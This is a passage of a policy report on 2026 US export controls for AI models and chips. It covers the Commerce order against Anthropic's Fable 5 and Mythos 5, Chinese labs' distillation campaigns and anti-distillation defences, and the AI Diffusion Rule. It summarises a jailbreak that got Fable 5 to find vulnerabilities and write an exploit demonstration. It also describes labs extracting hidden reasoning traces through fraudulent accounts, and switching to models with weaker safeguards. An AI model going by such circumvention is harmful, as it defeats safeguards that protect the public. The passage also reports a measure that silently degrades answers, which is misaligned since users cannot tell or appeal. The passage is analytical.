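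The rule had therefore not been formally repealed by June 2026, although Harvard Law Review treats it as already repealed. Commerce could have tried to apply it to Anthropic if the two models were above the threshold, but it would have had to reverse its own announcement, and the rule would have restricted only the models' weights.

### The June 2026 order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend against cyberattacks.

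The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called it the first export control to target specific AI models.

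Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. After two weeks of tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it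 tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the company is right about Kimi, Chinese hackers could have got the same help from a Chinese model, so cutting them off from Fable 5 did little for American security.

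On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was easier to release because it had few users and the government knew who they were.

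Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to detecting and dealing with security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. More specifically, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly. It also set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

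None of these published conditions concerns who Anthropic's customers are. The government had ordered the company to exclude foreigners but settled for a change to the model's safeguards and closer cooperation. It also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

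### The legal basis

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, analysed the order on 15 June, before its text was public. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, he named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and HSF Kramer (2026) mention one to Nvidia as recently as 2025. Egan did not consider the tool new, but he called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, for a product that had been free of export controls until then. He also warned that without broader safety rules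 for AI, Commerce might have to rely on one-off private orders, which leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Egan was right about the statute, but Lutnick relied on different powers under it. One power allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But they found no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every country and use.

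Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the question. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

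An order against Chinese firms alone would have been easier to defend, because China is one of the countries listed in the military-intelligence rule. Commerce would still have had to explain why a Chinese supermarket chain, for example, posed a military-intelligence risk, and to argue that access to a model is an export.

### Can a developer tell who is Chinese?

A rule aimed at China could define its targets by nationality, location or ownership. The choice makes a large difference to who loses access.

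| User | Rule against Chinese citizens | Rule against use in China | Rule against firms with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese researcher on a work visa at a US laboratory | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Private user in Beijing | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| German carmaker's office in Shanghai | Depends on the employee | Barred | Allowed |
| Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | Depends on the employee | Allowed | Barred |
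| ByteDance's US subsidiary, with American staff | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

Nationality is a poor test for a policy about firms. Limiting the June order to Chinese citizens would not have prevented the shutdown, because Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship to find them. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and few of them had given it proof of citizenship. A nationality rule can also exclude people whom American laboratories need. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept away some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards. Despite its breadth, the June order did not treat a Chinese company's American subsidiary as foreign, because the regulations count any company incorporated in the United States as American.

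Location is easier to check. A developer can see a customer's internet address and payment details. A VPN can disguise the address, but most businesses have no reason to hide their location. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so an order based on location would have required little change and would not have caused a shutdown. But it would not have restricted the Singapore subsidiaries.

Ownership is the right test in principle, and a developer can check it for companies that sign contracts. But tracing a parent company through several layers of holding companies takes time, and the developer does not always deal with the final customer. A law firm's note on Mondaq lists other routes to a model, including internal company tools and autonomous software agents that pass on requests. If a Thai company builds a customer-service program on Claude and sells it to a Chinese-owned shop in Bangkok,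 Anthropic may see only the Thai company. Employees can also sign up privately and use the model for work.

An order that covered only companies with Chinese parents and gave Anthropic enough time would probably have avoided the shutdown. Ninety minutes is not enough to check the ownership of thousands of business customers. A rule on models would let a developer keep serving everyone while it checked if the rule included a grace period and a knowledge test like those in the November rule.

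But that order would not have addressed the government's stated concern. A criminal in any country could have used the jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service would have been unlikely to register under its own name. The June case is good evidence that a sudden rule based on nationality fails, but much weaker evidence about a rule on Chinese companies, which nobody has yet tried.

### Options for a lasting rule

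BIS could restrict only models above a stated level of ability. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a holding category, to publish a threshold for all developers. Choosing how to measure ability would be difficult. Classification 4E091 used training compute, which is easy to count but does not show whether a model can write an exploit. Tests of hacking ability would be more accurate. Anthropic's results for Haiku and Kimi show the risk of skipping such tests, since the government acted against an ability that much weaker models apparently shared.

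A capability threshold may be the least restrictive kind of limit for ordinary Chinese businesses. They could keep buying slightly older or smaller American models, which are good enough for translation or customer service. The threshold would have to rise as other countries' models improved, or it would block abilities that Chinese firms could get at home.

**Control by customer.** BIS could instead bar access for all companies with a Chinese parent, or only for a list of developers and military suppliers. A list would be easier for sellers to apply and would not affect retailers and banks, but a listed firm could buy through an unlisted affiliate. Either version would have a stronger legal basis if the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, the most direct of the bills before Congress. Even then, BIS might need a new classification to replace 4E091.

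**Control by use.** The developer of a hosted model can see every question users ask it, whereas a chip seller cannot see what buyers do with its chips. Fable 5's classifiers already block dangerous requests from anyone, so they work even when a customer's nationality is unknown. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers have focused too little on such controls at the point of use, compared with chips. However, monitoring does little against distillation, and customers may object to it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy hurts it with customers.

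**Licences for trusted users.** This option would follow the example of the Mythos 5 release on 26 June. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, but said it did not want this to become "the long-term default". RANE (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Approving customers one by one makes sense for a tool like Mythos 5, which few organisations need. Doing the same for general-purpose models would shut out nearly all Chinese businesses and many others, because nobody would have vetted them yet.

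**A duty to identify customers.** Controls based on who the customer is need a way to identify customers. The duty that Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024 could be extended to model developers and their resellers, who would also record each customer's ultimate parent company. It would not itself ban anyone. It would be much cheaper if it applied only above a certain level of spending, since a few thousand large accounts are easier to check than hundreds of millions of users. ByteDance's billion-dollar account with Microsoft would be well above any sensible threshold. However, a distiller could avoid the check by opening many small accounts.

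These options work best together. A rule could let ordinary Chinese businesses use most models after an ownership check, and require licences only for the few models with exceptional hacking abilities. Developers would keep blocking dangerous requests from everyone. This would be a fully graduated restriction, but no 2026 proposal described in the sources combines all of these parts.

Several proposals cover what developers and officials must do or disclose, not which foreign customers may use a model. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 contains transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

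On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for voluntary government review of the strongest models before release. The executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, which Just Security pointed out would have needed statutory authority anyway. After the order to Anthropic, HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary such a review could be. Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers it voluntary in name only. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

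Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this arrangement with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Such a law could settle whether access to a model is an export, or make the question irrelevant by regulating access directly. Until Congress passes one, Commerce can send another letter like the one of 12 June, and a developer would have to decide within hours whether to obey it or challenge it in court.

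## Can AI companies keep Chinese firms off their own models?

American developers can turn customers away without an order from the Commerce Department, but even the strictest company ban has been evaded on a large scale. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies wherever they are located, yet it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026. Its newer defences seem to protect the most valuable part of what a model writes. Ordinary answers are much harder to protect, because whatever makes them useful to customers also makes them useful for training a rival model.

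### What each company allows

OpenAI has never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese developers used them anyway. In June 2024 the company warned that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it does not support. The block depends on where the traffic comes from, so OpenAI could still sell to Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries two years later.

Anthropic went further in September 2025, extending its ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region. BIS adopted a similar ownership test for rented chips 14 months later. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In 2026 it concentrated on enforcement. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can now demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail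 to provide it.

Google does not offer its Gemini models to developers in mainland China, but it sells to the same Singapore subsidiaries that OpenAI sells to. Microsoft is the most open of the four. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Microsoft said that nothing would change for its own Chinese customers, whom it serves from data centres outside China.

| Seller | What decides access | What Chinese firms could still buy in mid-2026 |
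|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Location | Direct access for some foreign subsidiaries |
| Anthropic | Location and ownership | Nothing, under its terms |
| Google | Location | Direct access for some foreign subsidiaries |
| Microsoft | Its own China policy | OpenAI's models through Azure, including for companies in China |

Together, these rules only partly limit Chinese firms' access. Ordinary Chinese businesses can still use some leading American models, though that access depends heavily on Microsoft. If every seller adopted Anthropic's rule, Chinese businesses would have no lawful way to use closed American models, even for customer service.

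### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

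SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic identified the companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, so this detail supports the accusation without proving it. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had replied publicly when it published its story.

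The second disclosure was much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
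| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover very different periods, so they are a poor guide to which lab was most active. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average is more than half of Alibaba's. There are no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a service reselling American models through a shell company.

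The labs mostly reached Claude through intermediaries that open accounts under false identities and resell access. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' output. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the questions contained passwords or police and military data. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told the customers where their data was going.

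Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a similar accusation in a joint advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

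Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's report. The agencies also name StepFun, and Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap makes the accusations more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In April, the Chinese embassy had dismissed a White House memo on the subject as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Neither phrase addresses the specific findings about accounts and traffic.

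OpenAI and Google have published less detailed evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary requests, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. In February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not name a company behind it.

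### What the counts leave out

An exchange can be a one-line translation or a long programming task, so two campaigns with the same number of exchanges may collect very different amounts of text. Exchanges also serve different purposes. Anthropic found that Zhipu made over 3 million requests during ten days in June and used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. This broke Anthropic's rules too, but it is closer to using a programming assistant than to copying a model.

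The counts also miss some copying, so the real volume may be higher. They include only traffic that Anthropic detected and could link to a particular lab, and they exclude records that a lab bought from someone else. The jump from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September is weak evidence that copying grew, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

The counts also don't show how much the copying improved Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats that as the core question raised by the February disclosure. A lab could collect millions of answers that teach its model little, or gain a lot from a small, well-chosen set. The agencies' phrase "critical core" is a claim about how important distillation is, and supporting it requires evidence about training results as well as traffic.

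### How the defences work

Leading models write out their intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a difficult question. The trace is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tested this by training a smaller model on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. The smaller model scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when trained with full reasoning traces, and 71.8 per cent when trained with summaries of the reasoning, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI ran a similar experiment and found that exact traces also produced better scores on cybersecurity tests.

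Both companies therefore show customers a summary and try to keep the full trace hidden. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 12 October, describes progress against attempts to get around this. The defences have three layers:

- **Limits on access to the reasoning.** Newer models tie a trace more closely to the conversation that produced it, and some also tie it to the customer's organisation.
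- **Classifiers.** These look for attempts to extract the trace and block them.
- **Higher costs for repeat offenders.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, 许 reports, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

According to Anthropic, "early evidence" suggests that these measures cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. EconoTimes explained that this figure refers to reasoning tokens extracted through Anthropic's platform. It does not cover the final answers, which any customer must be able to read. It also depends on what Anthropic can detect, so the measures would seem more effective than they are if a lab had found an unnoticed way in.

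A 90 per cent cut, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave about 15 million exchanges if it applied evenly to a campaign of Alibaba's size. That is nearly as many as all three labs generated in the February case, and Anthropic's own research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. A 99 per cent cut, the high end, would leave about 1.5 million, which would probably slow a lab down much more.

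The SWE-bench results also show that a student model can do well without the hidden text. The student that saw only summaries scored within nine points of the one that saw everything. Some of its ability came from earlier training, so the test does not show that summaries pass on most of Claude's skill.

OpenAI reported even better results in November. In an internal test, attackers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0 per cent of attempts but from GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.2 per cent (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The attackers were AI models that OpenAI had chosen, whereas a Chinese lab can look for weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. Anthropic caught one lab sending more than 12,000 trial requests to find approaches that worked. If each request had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, about 24 would succeed, and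 the lab could reuse the approaches behind them until OpenAI noticed.

A distiller can also switch to another model or another lab. Anthropic found that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American lab, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now cooperate against distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. This should make it harder for a banned customer to start again with a competitor, although companies that resell the labs' models would need to take part too.

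### What the defences cost other customers

Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. Even so, a company that sends a million harmless requests a month could have up to a thousand of them blocked, and still pay for them. The share of blocked requests that are harmless depends on how rare distillation is. If one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and the classifier catches all of those but also blocks one in a thousand of the others, about half of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

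A wrongful accusation can do far more damage than a blocked request. On 24 November an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user claimed that the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated quality tests had prompted the accusation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) stresses that nothing about the case is proven, because the user did not publish Anthropic's message and Anthropic had not commented two days later. But the scenario is plausible, because companies that test their software often send large batches of similar questions, as distillers do.

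Hiding the reasoning also has drawbacks for customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to check what an AI agent is doing, since the reasoning often shows the first sign that the agent has gone wrong. A customer who sees only a summary may notice too late. Some developers also have to rewrite their software to work with Anthropic's new limits on reasoning.

Anthropic has openly blocked requests, but when it released Fable 5 in June, it also announced safeguards that would, without telling the user, make the model less effective at helping to develop competing models. Anthropic expected these to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought it was the first time the company had announced a silent measure of this kind. A customer who receives a worse answer without a warning cannot appeal or tell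 whether the model made a mistake.

### Copying and ordinary use

Distillation is standard practice in the industry. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it is particularly challenging to stop "adversarial" distillation without discouraging authorised distillation, because the technique serves both purposes. A single request often looks the same in both cases. The difference lies in who sends it and how they use the answer, and the developer may be unable to see either.

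Examining accounts one at a time does not help much, because each one's usage can look ordinary. The 16 million exchanges in the February case average fewer than 700 per account. Moonshot spread its 300,000 relayed requests over 5,380 accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests a day each, and many ordinary chatbot users send more than that. Alibaba's accounts were busier, averaging about 860 exchanges each on the peak day, but a programmer running several AI agents could also reach that number.

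Developers therefore have to find connections between accounts. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all at once. OpenAI takes a similar approach and has banned thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's November report. Linking accounts works best against large campaigns, because a lab that needs millions of answers must repeat itself and leaves more traces. A small team that collects 50,000 well-chosen answers would be much harder to find.

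Moonshot's relayed questions show that copying and ordinary use can take place in the same exchange. A customer asked Kimi, Moonshot's model, for help with a real task, and Moonshot relayed the question to Claude, which answered it. The exchange became material for distillation only when Moonshot saved it for training, so no classifier could have recognised the copying from the question.

A total ban makes the sorting harder in another way. Many people in China want Claude for ordinary work, and the ban sends them to the same resellers that serve the labs. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some resellers secretly record their customers' conversations and sell the records to AI developers. Anthropic attributes this secondary market to the spread of services that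 get around its access restrictions. So the ban keeps some Chinese labs from buying answers directly, but it also helps create a supply that they can buy from others.

Selling to ordinary Chinese businesses under their verified names could shrink that supply. A retailer with a lawful contract would have no reason to use a reseller, and the traffic that stayed with resellers would be more suspicious. The seller could also cap each customer's volume and check for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Verified customers could still cheat, as OpenAI's suspicions about Alibaba in June suggest, but the seller would know which customer to cut off, and the customer would risk losing its contract.

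A private ban can thus make industrial copying slower and more expensive, especially when it protects reasoning traces. It is much less useful for distinguishing a Chinese lab from a Chinese shop, and Anthropic's ownership rule bars both.

### Do the companies have commercial motives?

AI companies do restrict Chinese firms' access to their models, but their motives differ. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers in any country, including the United States, to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. This protects its business whether or not the competitor is Chinese. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model loses money if a rival can sell something similar at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made nearly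 the same point in April.

Yet enforcing a ban costs AI companies revenue, because distillers pay for their tokens. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Turning away distillers has since cost it further "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens, Xu reports. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. Microsoft has more revenue at risk than most companies because of its billion-dollar ByteDance account.

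The security argument does not depend on these motives. Anthropic warns that a copied model may keep a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities but lose the safeguards that limited its use. That concern is reasonable, and it also applies when a careless American start-up does the copying. It is a better reason to strictly protect models with dangerous abilities than to deny Chinese firms routine services, such as translating a supermarket's product descriptions.

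OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to 新智元. A law could stop distillers from moving to whichever seller checks its customers least, which no company can do alone. It would also suit the companies that already refuse Chinese customers, because their competitors would have to give up the same sales.

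## Can controls be set in tiers by chip, country and customer?

Companies that sell access to AI models struggle to tell a Chinese laboratory from a Chinese shop. Chips should be easier to sort into tiers, because they are physical goods with published specifications. The US government has tried capping the computing power that whole countries could import, letting companies sell China weaker chips but not stronger ones, and requiring licences for exports to places where chips tend to go missing. BIS never enforced the country caps. The limits on chip performance changed what Nvidia sold, but it kept designing products that fell just below them.

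### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the goal was for the world's AI to run "on American rails" without letting China buy the same chips through third countries. CSIS analyst Harithas (2025) described the rule as a sweeping framework that replaced simple controls on China and a few other countries. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country.

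| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for buyers whose ultimate parent is also in this group |
| Everyone else | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Singapore and Brazil | BIS would normally approve licences up to a national cap, then refuse them |
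| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse |

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s or 22,000 newer B200s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

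The exceptions were generous. A buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap. The White House expected this allowance to cover the great majority of orders, such as those from universities and hospitals. Smugglers could also have used it to buy about 51,000 chips a year through 30 front companies. However, the allowance excluded sales through distributors, and each buyer had to certify that it was within the limit.

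Trusted companies, which had to meet strict security standards, could import far more. One from the middle group of countries could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years for a single country. One from an allied country faced no fixed limit, but could place no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-group country and 25 per cent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

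An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's cap, but chips belonging to trusted companies did not count towards it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The cap therefore mainly limited buyers that had not passed the security checks, and gave them a strong reason to apply for trusted status or rent from a company that had it.

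### Why the country caps failed

Industry objected at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which earned more from chips sold abroad than in the United States, had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. Heise's *New export restrictions* reported that Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would "rig market outcomes". A trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and TSMC warned that more restrictions could disrupt supply chains and scare off partners. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's reply that the controls would not stifle innovation and took account of allies' wish to share in AI's benefits.

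Some of those allies disagreed. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members that the rule put in the middle group, including Portugal and Poland. Goods move freely within the EU, but a German company would have needed American permission to send its chips to a data centre in Warsaw. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers, whose countries are all in NATO, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

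The allies' complaint was stronger than the industry's. Nvidia would have opposed almost any limit on its sales, but Estonia had no obvious reason to accept the same treatment as countries where chips were already being diverted. The United States also needs other governments' customs officers to find diverted chips, and those governments have less reason to help if Washington treats their country as a diversion risk.

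On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the requirements "burdensome" but targeted China more narrowly, according to the research company Kharon. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, asking companies to check more carefully where their chips were going.

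Because BIS left the text in the federal code for another 18 months, companies had to judge which parts still applied. For example, Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China had needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, but the half-finished repeal made it unclear whether they still did. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

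BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, seven weeks after its own deadline. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It also restored the narrower country list that the rule had replaced, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. The US therefore still sorts countries into groups, but without national caps. No exporter ever had to comply with those caps, so it is unknown whether they would have reduced smuggling.

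### Chips built to fit under the line

The limits on individual chips have lasted much longer. In October 2022 BIS required a licence to sell China any chip that both reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 barely met both thresholds. Within about a month Nvidia was offering China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later offered the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

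BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed, so that a high TPP alone was enough to require a licence. It also began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from combining many small chips that were each below the limit. The new rules also required a licence or advance notice to BIS for some data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 2,400.

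Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, which was 1.3 per cent below the new threshold and 15 per cent of the H100's. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, and BIS did not limit memory speed. A model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed for this task. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but very useful for running them.

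| Chip | TPP | Memory speed, terabytes per second | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No licence until April 2025; licences available from that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

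Nvidia obeyed the rule by designing chips just below the published limits, so it would be unfair to call those designs evasion. The limits also made Chinese buyers accept worse chips. The A800 and H800 were a problem because BIS had limited the speed of connections between chips, which engineers could partly work around, but not calculating speed. A limit has to cover whatever the chip will be used for, and that use changed as developers devoted more of their computing power to running models.

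When a Chinese company designs a chip and a foreign factory makes it, the factory may have only the designer's word that the chip is below the limit. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore told factories and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced chips were above the limit unless a trusted designer or specified evidence showed otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that companies had asked for more guidance on these checks. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is based in a country for which the chips need a licence.

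### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

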